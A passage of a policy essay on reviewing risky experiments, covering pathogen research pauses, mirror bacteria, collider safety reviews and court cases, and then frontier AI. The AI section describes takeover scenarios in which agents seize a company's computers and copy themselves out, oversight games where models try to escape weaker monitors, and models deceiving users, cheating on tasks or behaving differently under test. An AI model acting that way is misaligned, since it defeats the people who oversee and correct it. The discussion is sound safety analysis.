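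CIDRAP reported a planned start in mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies issue guidance and the review body is set up. ASPR has published no reviews under the new policy, but has announced that a federally funded research centre will run the body. Private research remains largely outside the system. Institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but others are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

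### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Natural proteins are built from one form of their building blocks, and DNA contains one form of its sugar. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them, partly to learn how life works. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

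In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Several, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had themselves worked towards creating one. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that keep natural bacteria in check recognise their hosts in the same way. A mirror bacterium might evade both, spread through soil and water, and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least ten years.

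One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most food has the wrong handedness. The 38 scientists answered that some nutrients have no handedness and that ordinary bacteria can live on them. This removes the most obvious reason to think a mirror bacterium could not flourish in the wild, though it does not show that one would. Others objected that restricting research so far in advance would hold back useful chemistry over a speculative danger. The group had said that work on mirror-image drugs should continue, but how close research may come to a living mirror cell is a harder question.

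Scientists discussed mirror organisms in February 2025 at a meeting to mark fifty years since Asilomar, and later that year in Paris and Manchester. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating them. The American policy of July 2026 lists their creation among the outcomes that are ineligible for funding. Huxiu reports that no government has yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is appropriate now.

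Until 2024, mirror life was close to an unknown unknown. A trigger based on a list or a measurement would have failed because the organism did not exist. A trigger based on foreseeable outcomes would probably have failed too, since public funders had supported early work without treating it as a threat. A trigger based on novelty would have applied. In practice, the danger came to light when synthetic biologists asked immunologists and ecologists what such an organism might do. Nobody can build one yet, so refusing to make it delays almost nothing, whereas the suspended tuberculosis studies were already under way.

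### The price of each trigger

| Measure | What triggered it | Delay | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 pause | A new technique | About seven months for most of the postponed work | Dangerous natural organisms |
| 2014 pause | Three kinds of virus, with a foreseeable outcome | 21 projects affected; more than four years for two of them | Other pathogens and private research |
| 2017 framework | A foreseeable outcome, with two required properties | Four projects reviewed | Contagious viruses with low fatality, and private research |
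| 2025 suspensions | A broad set of outcomes | More than 40 projects, most of them for over a year | Private research |

The 1974 pause has the best record of limiting the burden on research, because it covered a narrow class of work and ended once scientists had agreed on precautions. The 2017 framework held up very few projects, but its definition would have excluded some viruses capable of causing a pandemic. The 2025 suspensions delayed research the most. Huxiu reports that 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026, about 14 months after they stopped, which adds up to about 47 project-years of lost work. That is nearly twice the delay to harmless projects in the original screening example, even though the trigger in that example sent 109 projects to review.

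Much of this delay had little to do with where the trigger was set. The two bird flu projects waited more than four years mainly because the government stopped them before it had a procedure for reviewing them, and it did the same in 2025. A broad trigger is workable if reviewers are ready and can clear obviously harmless projects within days. It should select projects by how bad the outcome could be, whether or not that outcome seems likely, because reviewers are supposed to assess the likelihood. Novelty alone should be enough to require review for the few projects that create a new class of organism, even if nobody has yet described a danger.

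## Who should review, and with what powers

The people who understand an unprecedented experiment best usually want it to go ahead, which makes choosing reviewers difficult. In particle physics, it is hard to find experts who don't have a stake in the work. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes the other half as their friends and acquaintances. Physicists in this circle may suffer professionally for finding a fault in a safety argument that outsiders may not be able to follow.

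### Who wrote the collider reports

CERN's management commissioned the 2008 safety report on the LHC from Ellis and four other physicists. The report lists four of the five in CERN's theory division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. The legal scholar Eric Johnson counts all five as CERN physicists, because the report's first version listed Tkachev at CERN too. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the four in the theory division, had also co-written the paper that supports the report's case on black holes, so he was partly reviewing his own work. His co-author, Steven Giddings, worked in California but expected to take up a visiting position at CERN.

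The earlier panel, which reported in 2003, was more independent. All but one of its members came from outside CERN, according to *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010). But independence alone does not make a good review, since the insiders of 2008 produced the better argument about black holes.

John Ellis, the first author of the 2008 report, told Cartlidge that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". To Johnson, this seems to confirm his suspicion that the result was fixed. But Ellis had just explained that the same cosmic-ray evidence counts against every new speculation, and he added that the community had a right to see CERN demonstrate its case. Someone who has watched an argument survive many challenges can reasonably expect it to survive the next one. That expectation is still awkward in a reviewer, whose job is to look for a challenge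 that succeeds.

CERN's physicists also avoided giving probabilities. When Ellis presented the report to colleagues in 2008, a listener said he had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." The listener's point was that critics can multiply even a tiny probability by the loss of the whole world. Ellis also described approaching Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who had put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million. Rees then gave Ellis a statement saying that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

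People often mistake an upper limit for an estimate, which is a good reason for this caution. But nobody can compare a verbal assurance with an acceptable level of risk, and the wording can get stronger as others repeat it. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues, relying on their paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the report "proof" that the collider was safe.

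CERN defends its safety review in *The safety of the LHC*. The 20 members of the Scientific Policy Committee who endorsed the safety report were external scientists, including a Nobel laureate. A leading journal's anonymous referees checked Giddings and Mangano's paper, another journal published the safety report, and physicists' societies in three countries endorsed the report's conclusions. CERN's defenders also answered critics in public. Two German specialists found that one critic, Otto Rössler, had misunderstood general relativity and relied on a theory of gravity disproved in 1915.

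Publication is the strongest part of this defence, because it let anyone criticise the argument, and several people did. The committee's endorsement is weaker evidence of independence. Its members did not work for CERN, but they advised its governing council on what research to do, so they were judging a programme they had helped to guide. Only the council, which represented the governments that had paid for the machine, could have stopped it.

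### Agencies that regulate themselves

Johnson found that US law mostly leaves federal agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough. When Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, it told the commission to make its own safety rules. In 1974 Congress split the commission in two. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating commercial nuclear power, while the research went to what became the Department of Energy, which continued to regulate itself.

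While regulating themselves, the department and its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes, let millions of gallons of waste reach groundwater, and injected people with plutonium without their knowledge. In 1999 a task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended outside regulation to end the "inherent conflict of interest", although the change would have given the commission more work. The reform stalled, and the department was still regulating itself when Johnson wrote in 2016.

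Courts offer little help. Nobody can sue the federal government unless it consents, and each of the laws that give consent has a gap:

- The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for compensation, but only after an injury, and not for decisions that involve an agency's discretion. Judges read this exception broadly. When a government employee winched the door of a wrecked car while a police bomb technician was leaning inside, and the car struck her head, an appeals court held that using the winch was a discretionary decision.
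- The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions by agencies. Congress wrote it mainly for agencies that make rules and settle cases, and it is unclear whether it covers a decision to run an experiment.
- The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study and publish the environmental effects of major projects. In 1997 opponents used it to try to stop NASA launching the Cassini spacecraft, which carried plutonium. The judge found that NASA had considered the dangers adequately and held that the court could not second-guess its expertise.

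An agency can therefore study a danger carefully, publish the study, and accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

### The collider lawsuits

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the alarm about RHIC, sued in California in 1999 and in New York in 2000. Cartlidge reports that the California court said it had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York and that the New York court dismissed the second suit because the first was still under way.

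In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii over the LHC. They argued that the US government had to produce an environmental study because it had helped pay for the collider. Winning would have required only that study. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case*, Judge Helen Gillmor found the American role too small for the law to apply, although she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that Wagner also lost his appeal. The judges held that he had shown no "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the collider.

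European plaintiffs also failed. A Swiss court dismissed a claim because CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity in their courts. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email without giving reasons. Opponents in Germany instead asked the courts to make the German government use its membership of CERN to prevent full-power operation.

Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a woman's complaint in early 2010. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges held that she could not coherently explain how the disaster she feared would happen, and added that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a later German ruling that a hazard was impossible, given CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports.

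Most of these courts never ruled on whether the collider was safe, and the German court that did relied on the reports the collider's opponents disputed. The plaintiffs may still have deserved to lose, since Rössler's physics was wrong and nobody had described a likely disaster.

### Judging the assessors instead of the physics

Johnson thinks courts should hear such cases on their merits. Courts can stop dangerous activities before anyone is hurt. In 1946 an American appeals court stopped a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine beneath a railway, although the court accepted that a fatal landslide was unlikely. Courts can also compel people to hand over documents and testify, which might reveal doubts that physicists had kept to themselves.

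But a judge cannot settle the physics. Johnson spent far longer on it than a judge could and still felt unable to say which side was right. Cost-benefit analysis does not help either. Posner had calculated that RHIC would make a net loss of $100 million, including the risk of extinction. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses, the value of the research and the value of a life, with others that seemed just as reasonable, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

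He therefore proposes that judges ask four questions about the people and the reasoning behind a safety case. Is the theory so new that it may soon change? How many chances for ordinary error does the argument contain? Could loyalty to a group, or years of work on the project, have led honest people to overlook a danger? And what do the assessors stand to gain?

Someone without scientific training can find real weaknesses this way. Johnson noticed that the black-hole argument relied on eight white dwarf stars, and that the data cited for five of them came from a single 2007 paper. The astronomers probably didn't expect anyone to rest the safety of the Earth on their measurements. Johnson also observed that a drug company would cause a scandal if it asked five of its own employees to certify a new drug.

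Evidence about people is often ambiguous, though. During his 2008 talk, Ellis asked anyone who believed black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded the audience that he was holding a laser pointer. Johnson sees the remark as a hint that dissent was unwelcome, but it was also plainly a joke.

Johnson also suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent", but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she said that unlikely events need attention when their effects are large, and that experts have conflicts of interest. The contrast is a good reason to question her further. It doesn't show she was wrong about the collider, because a well-tested physical theory may deserve more trust than a bank's model of house prices.

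We can test Johnson's four questions on cases where we know the answer. The physicists at Los Alamos had new theory, no measurements of the crucial reaction, a war to win and years of work at stake. A judge using the questions would have distrusted their argument about the atmosphere, which was correct. Kent found the mistakes in the RHIC papers by checking their reasoning, without needing to know anything about the authors' motives.

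The questions also do little to separate dangerous experiments from safe ones, because nearly every large experiment at the frontier has new theory, a complicated argument and careers depending on it. The risk depends on both the chance that a safety argument is unsound and the chance of catastrophe if it is, and the questions help a judge estimate only the first. Ellis made a similar objection when he told Cartlidge that a court could not avoid asking whether the science was right. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, feared that the verdict would go to whichever side had the "silver tongue".

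Under one common standard for temporary orders, an American judge may halt an activity if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. Anyone who alleges the end of the world automatically meets the second condition. If new theory and career interests were enough to raise serious questions, an objector could stop almost any big experiment for the years a trial can take. Johnson does not want frivolous objectors to control the courts, but his questions do not remove this danger.

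They would work better for deciding whether a project's own safety case can be accepted as final. A judge who found that the assessors had too much at stake could order a new assessment by other people without deciding whether the experiment was dangerous.

### Limits, opponents and boards

Kent wants people to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and wants the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Deciding how many expected deaths are too many doesn't require expertise in physics. Setting the limit beforehand also prevents a laboratory from calculating the risk first and then calling the result comfortable, as the first RHIC report did. But the limit can't be applied if the laboratory declines to state a probability, as CERN did, so the rule would have to require one. That probability would also have to allow for the chance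 that the safety argument is wrong.

The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed two opposing teams. A "blue team" would assess the experiment as objectively as possible, while a "red team" would try to prove it dangerous. Ord and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement. RHIC provides some evidence that opposing reviewers can find flaws even when they agree on the conclusion. The two groups that wrote about it both thought it safe, and each found substantial weaknesses in the other's analysis.

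A red team would also make dissent easier. When Calogero criticised the RHIC assessments, he thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid associating them with his views. Johnson points out that a physicist who speaks out has little to gain. If the experiment runs safely, the critic looks foolish, and if the warning stops it, nobody will know whether the critic was right. Someone whose job is to find faults can more easily justify raising them. But a red team will produce objections whether or not the experiment is dangerous, so a third party has to decide which objections matter.

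That third party could be a standing review board of the kind Posner favoured. A permanent board could learn from one case to the next and examine a project before construction, unlike a panel assembled after a newspaper story. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something comparable for commercial reactors. The national body planned under the American biology policy of July 2026 will also be permanent, but it will only make recommendations.

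| Design | Access | Competence | Independence | Approval power | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's 2008 group | Full | High | Low | None | Full report |
| Courts judging the assessors | Can compel documents and testimony | Low in physics, high in weighing witnesses | High | Yes, by court order | Usually a public judgment |
| Limit agreed in advance | Not needed to set the limit, but needed to check it | No physics needed to set the limit | High if outsiders help to set it | Only if the law makes the limit binding | The limit has to be public |
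| Red and blue teams | Whatever the project or the law allows | High | Depends on who picks and pays the red team | None | Best if both sides publish |
| Standing board | Whatever the law allows | Grows with experience | High at first, but may decline | If the law grants it | If the law requires it |

These designs can be combined so that the strengths of one offset the weaknesses of another. A board could use a limit set by others, hear both teams and publish its reasons, while the courts enforced access and checked that the board followed its own rules. Publication may need exceptions outside physics. Reviewers in biology may have to publish their verdict and reasoning without the method, because a full account of how to make a virus more contagious, unlike a collider's safety case, is not safe to publish.

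### Competence and capture

The most common objection to outside reviewers is that they know too little. Ellis thought that even well-educated physicists might not understand Giddings and Mangano's paper without training in particle physics. Rössler, for example, made errors when his criticism went beyond his own subject.

Few safety cases rely on only one field. The safety case for the LHC depends on particle theory, but also on the ages and masses of stars, the behaviour of dense matter and a long chain of calculation. Astronomers, statisticians and other physicists can each check a part. Insiders are needed to explain the experiment and answer questions, but that doesn't mean they should also decide whether their answers are good enough.

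Reviewers can also lose their independence over time, which political scientists call *capture*. They may hope for jobs or funding from the people they review, or come to share their outlook. A permanent board is more exposed to this than a judge, who may hear one such case in a lifetime, but a board also gains its expertise from those years of contact. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies face the same difficulty. Fixed terms, money from a source the project does not control, and members from several fields would reduce the danger. Publishing a board's findings would also help, because outsiders could then see whether it ever finds anything wrong.

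### Delay and false confidence

Reviewers with approval power have a reason to be too cautious. They will be blamed for approving an experiment that kills a thousand people, but not for blocking a safe one, because nobody will learn it was safe if it is never run.

Once a machine exists, there is pressure to use it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in an environmental case about a human instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". The LHC had cost billions by the time the 2008 group began work. An early review avoids much of this pressure, and changes are cheaper while the design is on paper. A final check, however, has to wait until the machine is ready.

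One compromise is to let reviewers stop an experiment for a limited time, such as a year, and require them to publish the specific gap they want the project to close. A longer ban would need a decision by an elected government. CERN's entire 2014 budget was about 1.1 billion Swiss francs, so a year's halt would cost roughly as much as the $1 billion review in the earlier break-even example.

Requiring approval can also make people careless. Suppose a project's own checks catch 90 percent of serious faults and outside reviewers catch half of the rest, so 5 percent get through. If the staff relax because they expect reviewers to catch mistakes, and their own checks now catch only 80 percent, 10 percent get through, the same as with careful staff and no outside review. Reviewers can discourage this by refusing to start until the project has submitted a complete safety case, and by publishing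 the faults that its staff missed.

The public can read too much into an approval as well. If reviewers would catch half of all real dangers and they find none, our estimate of the risk should only about halve, and only for what they examined. Brookhaven upgraded RHIC and extended its programme long past the ten years of collisions that the original reports had considered, without a new safety assessment. An approval should therefore specify the energy, the number of collisions and the period it covers, and lapse when the experiment goes beyond any of them.

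## Whether frontier AI development is such an experiment

An approval for a collider can specify the energy and number of its collisions, but one for an AI model is harder to write because the same model can translate a letter, find flaws in software and help design its successor. *Frontier* models are the most capable ones at a given time. A company *trains* one by using thousands of computer chips to adjust billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model does well on a very large set of examples and practice tasks. The company's staff then use the model, and the company may release it later.

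People fear two kinds of catastrophe. Someone might use a model to do great harm, for instance by making a biological weapon, or the developers might lose control of it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training models from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, lectured on loss of control in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an "AI takeover", in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

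### Training, internal use and release

| Feature | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precedent | Yes, if the model is far more capable than any before it | Yes, if it does work that nobody has given to a model before | Partly, since staff have already used it |
| Irreversible harm without limit | If someone steals the weights, or the model can act outside its practice tasks | If it takes over the company's computers or copies itself elsewhere | If users can do lasting harm with it, and nobody can recall published weights |
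| Harm to outsiders | Yes | Yes, and they may not know the model exists | Yes, though many of them also benefit |
| Avoidable | The company can decline to train it | The company can limit its access or switch it off | The company can hold it back, unless the weights have leaked |

Precedent is again a matter of degree. Companies have trained a long series of models without catastrophe. Training a model slightly better than the last is hardly a new kind of experiment, but building a *superintelligence*, a system much better than people at almost everything, would be. The four features therefore fit large jumps in ability much better than routine updates.

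Release is the most visible point of no return, at least for a company that publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then copy them. A company that only sells access over the internet can withdraw it. But an AI takeover could begin before release. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario of Christiano's in which a swarm of AI agents working inside a company gains control of it and copies itself to outside computers, none of which requires a release.

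In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that if a company built a very powerful model and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the model would leak or that someone would steal it. On that view, training already creates the hazard, just as making an engineered virus does. A review at release would catch some dangers from customers, but by then the model would have worked with the company's own code and computers, and a thief might have copied it.

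An earlier review needs a trigger that a company can check before training starts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a company knows in advance. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring by an international coalition, and runs above 10²⁴ would be prohibited. The second limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. However, better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computing can achieve, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows which amount becomes dangerous. A further check before internal use could measure what the finished model can do.

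### Closer to viruses than to colliders

Physicists could point to white dwarfs that had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. AI has no natural counterpart of this kind, so nobody can use observations of nature to set an upper limit on its risk.

Pathogen research is a closer comparison. A virus and an AI model can both spread beyond the laboratory that made them, other laboratories can repeat the work, and the same research may save lives. In both cases, researchers can measure the full danger only once the virus or model exists. But an altered virus usually has natural relatives whose outbreaks epidemiologists have studied. An AI model, unlike a virus, might also act differently because someone is testing it. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

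AI developers do have plenty of evidence from earlier models. Just as RHIC's measurements helped to show that the LHC was safe, an AI company can learn from its earlier models, which it can test millions of times and partly examine from the inside. This evidence is useful for the next model if dangerous behaviour changes gradually as ability grows. If the behaviour appears only in a model able to get away with it, a clean record among weaker models does not show that the next one is safe. Similarly, the Earth's survival of any fast black holes did not show what a slow one would do.

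### What the experts think

The physicists who worried about RHIC argued over limits such as 1 in 50 million, far below the figures AI researchers give for AI. In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of a takeover within the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and higher still if developers went ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view of the full-speed case as a 50 percent chance of disaster. Christiano also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. If nearly all of the roughly 10 percent risk comes from that possibility, superintelligence would lead to a takeover about 30 percent of the time.

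CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic publicly gave this estimate in September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, called 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate".

Surveys give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a panel of experts who estimated, in May and June 2026, the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. They made one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of an older, larger survey.

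| Who answered | Feared outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no date | 5 percent |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | More than a tenth of people killed | 0.08 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2100 |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than a tenth of people killed | 1 percent by 2030, 10 percent by 2100 |

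There are good reasons to distrust all these numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions took the existential danger for granted. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied, so people who worry about extinction may have been likelier to answer. Audiences can be extreme. At a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the median answer to nearly the same question was between 40 and 60 percent before the event began. When a team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question of what worried them most, they found "a very different story", as they put it in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

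Individual experts' estimates of the probability of doom from AI range from effectively zero to 99.9 percent, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many give no date and that experts mean different things by doom. The limits on collider risk were calculated upper bounds, with the true risk probably far below them, whereas an expert's estimate of 10 percent is a personal judgement that could be too high or too low. It is still strange for prominent insiders to make such judgements about their own industry, and no physicist who worked on RHIC gave a figure anywhere near that high.

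### Calculating a Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) want to replace such judgements with a calculation. They call the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence the *Compton constant*, after the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set on the risk from the first atomic bomb. Co-author Max Tegmark, who had earlier worked with Nick Bostrom on vacuum decay, wants companies to calculate this probability before they build a superintelligence.

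Their starting point is a plan for controlling AI known as *scalable oversight*, in which a weaker but trusted model supervises a stronger one. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In one game, the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects it. In another, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens. Engels and colleagues rated the players as chess federations do. If the Houdini's rating is *H* and the Guard's is *G*, the Guard's chance of winning is

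1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The researchers then plotted skill at each game against general ability to predict what happens when the gap in ability grows. Oversight can also proceed in steps, with each newly trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps works 90 percent of the time, all three succeed only about 73 percent of the time.

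With a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven, the Guard had poor odds even with the best number of steps. It succeeded 9.4 percent of the time in the escape game, 10 percent with the hidden flaws and 13.5 percent in Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer. It succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in the fourth game, judging a debate, but tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time.

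These results show that supervision by a weaker model cannot be assumed to work even in simple settings, but they do not estimate the chance of losing control of a real system. The researchers told the models to play the villain, the hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and acting out an escape is much easier than escaping. Engels and colleagues say that such an estimate would first require more realistic tests.

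A good score would also be weak evidence. Engels and colleagues ran 50 escape games for each pair of models. If a Guard had won all 50, its chance of failure could still be as high as about 6 percent, by the same reasoning as for the lorries on the bridge. To lower that limit to one in a million, the Guard would have to win about three million games in a row. A company could run that many, but the games would also have to resemble the real situation closely, which is the same problem that arose with the Moon and RHIC. If there is a 10 percent chance that they don't, and a 10 percent chance of losing control in that case, the risk is at least 1 percent however many games the Guard wins.

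A company that instead based its figure on how well such supervision works in practice would have little experience to draw on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier company using these methods in production. No one has demonstrated a complete safety case for using powerful models that might be working against their developers, either.

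The name is also unfortunate. Engels and colleagues give Compton's limit as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure Pearl Buck printed, and they acknowledge that the story is apocryphal. An AI company could likewise announce a reassuring constant without calculating it. The requirement would be more useful if outsiders set the acceptable limit first and the company had to publish its assumptions. A high figure would then be a reason to stop, but a low one would not be enough to justify proceeding.

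The constant also measures the risk from only one occasion, and repeated risks add up. With a 10 percent risk each year, people would more likely than not lose control within seven years.

### When a year's delay pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when the risk *p* is greater than *b*/(*dL*), the break-even point derived earlier. Suppose that delaying frontier AI for a year costs $1 trillion (*b*), about 1 percent of annual world output. If reviewers have a 50 percent chance of finding a real danger (*d*) and the value of the lives at stake (*L*) is the same as before, the review is worth its cost when *p* is above 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 40,000.

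Christiano's 10 percent is 4,000 times the threshold. Even if his estimate is 1,000 times too high, the review is worthwhile. The panel's forecasts are less decisive. Assuming slow AI progress, its median forecast was a 0.08 percent chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. If such a disaster killed exactly a tenth, and the risk is spread evenly over about four years, that is equivalent to a yearly chance of 2 × 10⁻⁵ of losing everyone, which is just below the threshold. Assuming rapid progress, the equivalent yearly chance is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the threshold.

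Delay may also lead to more deaths, because AI could speed up medical research. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay could cause at most that many deaths, and only if AI were about to abolish death. The table gives the lowest risk at which a review is worthwhile, including the original $1 trillion cost.

| Deaths caused by the delay | Reviewers find half of real dangers | They find 10 percent | They find 1 percent |
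|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 percent | 0.0125 percent | 0.125 percent |
| 1 million | 0.03 percent | 0.14 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 60 million | 1.5 percent | 7.5 percent | 75 percent |

At Christiano's estimate, a review is worthwhile in every case in the table except the bottom right corner. At the panel's estimate for rapid progress, it is worthwhile only in the top row, and only if reviewers are fairly good at finding dangers. Shorter reviews are easier to justify. If a three-month review costs a quarter as much and reveals nearly as much, the thresholds fall by about three quarters.

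The thresholds in the table also depend on competitors. If a review leads a company to stop a dangerous model, but there is a 90 percent chance that a competitor will cause the same catastrophe anyway, the review prevents only a tenth of the expected loss. Every threshold is then ten times higher.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimating a probability requires either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that neither exists for AI catastrophe. They also object to restricting people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

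They would rather make society more *resilient*, meaning better able to absorb harm from any source. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and hospitals could get help finding flaws in their software before attackers do. These measures are useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. Requiring licences to build powerful models would concentrate the technology in a few hands, and the protection would fail once someone found a cheaper way to train them.

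This argument is persuasive about misuse, where damage is usually limited and many defences lie outside the AI company. It is much less persuasive about a takeover, since a society can be resilient only to things it survives. Narayanan and Kapoor consider takeover the most speculative danger, and they define a speculative risk as one that may be zero, where further research could resolve the uncertainty. But waiting is most valuable for such risks, because research done during the delay can provide the missing information.

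They also object less to review than to bans, and their objections apply mainly to approval power. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, describes voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

### Learning from small failures

Narayanan and Kapoor also defend trial and error. They argue that a system has to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that robbed a shop when told to fetch paperclips quickly would not be put in charge of a factory. As long as abilities grow gradually, failures should appear while they are still small enough to survive, and engineers can learn from them as they learned to make better boilers after earlier ones burst.

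Some of the evidence supports this. Experts on the 2026 panel estimated a 62 percent chance that an AI accident or attack would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some forecasters expected such warnings to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. Small failures are already occurring. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, about a 2026 survey of national security professionals, mentions recent security incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models.

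But the argument depends on organisations being patient, and the AI companies may be the exception because they have strong reasons to hand their own research over to AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, warns that automated research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. If the next large jump comes within months of the first serious failure, there will be little time to learn from that failure. Semafor describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually, which makes his change of mind more notable, though it is still one person's judgement.

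Trial and error also requires failures to be visible. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by models as an engineering problem, and note that testers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. Scher and colleagues reply that today's models lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts, and they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems whose failures nobody could recover from.

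### Rivals and people who cannot wait

Competition is the most practical objection to delay. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kapoor and Narayanan also put the gap at months. A three-month review of American companies alone would therefore use up about half their lead. A year-long review would use up all of it and, if the rival were less careful, could itself contribute to a catastrophe. An international agreement would avoid the problem, but an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it might be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

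The objection also depends on security, because building a model first gives little protection if a rival can steal the finished model. Christiano therefore argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their weights and research secret. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

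Bostrom raises a different objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). For people now alive, he writes, building superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" (old age and disease) than like Russian roulette. If superintelligence could extend someone's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, building it would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing them.

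That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The decision about review is between building it now and building it somewhat later, and a patient who can wait a month for test results before surgery usually should. Surgeons also need the patient's consent, and the world's eight billion people have not consented to building superintelligence. The calculation also leaves out later generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply defending the paper accepts that the calculation reflects only one part of a plausible moral view. Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead* and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

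In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom recommends, under many assumptions, moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The pause would leave time for a review of a real system. If Christiano is right about theft and internal use, however, the pause would come after the most dangerous step.

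### The case for halting

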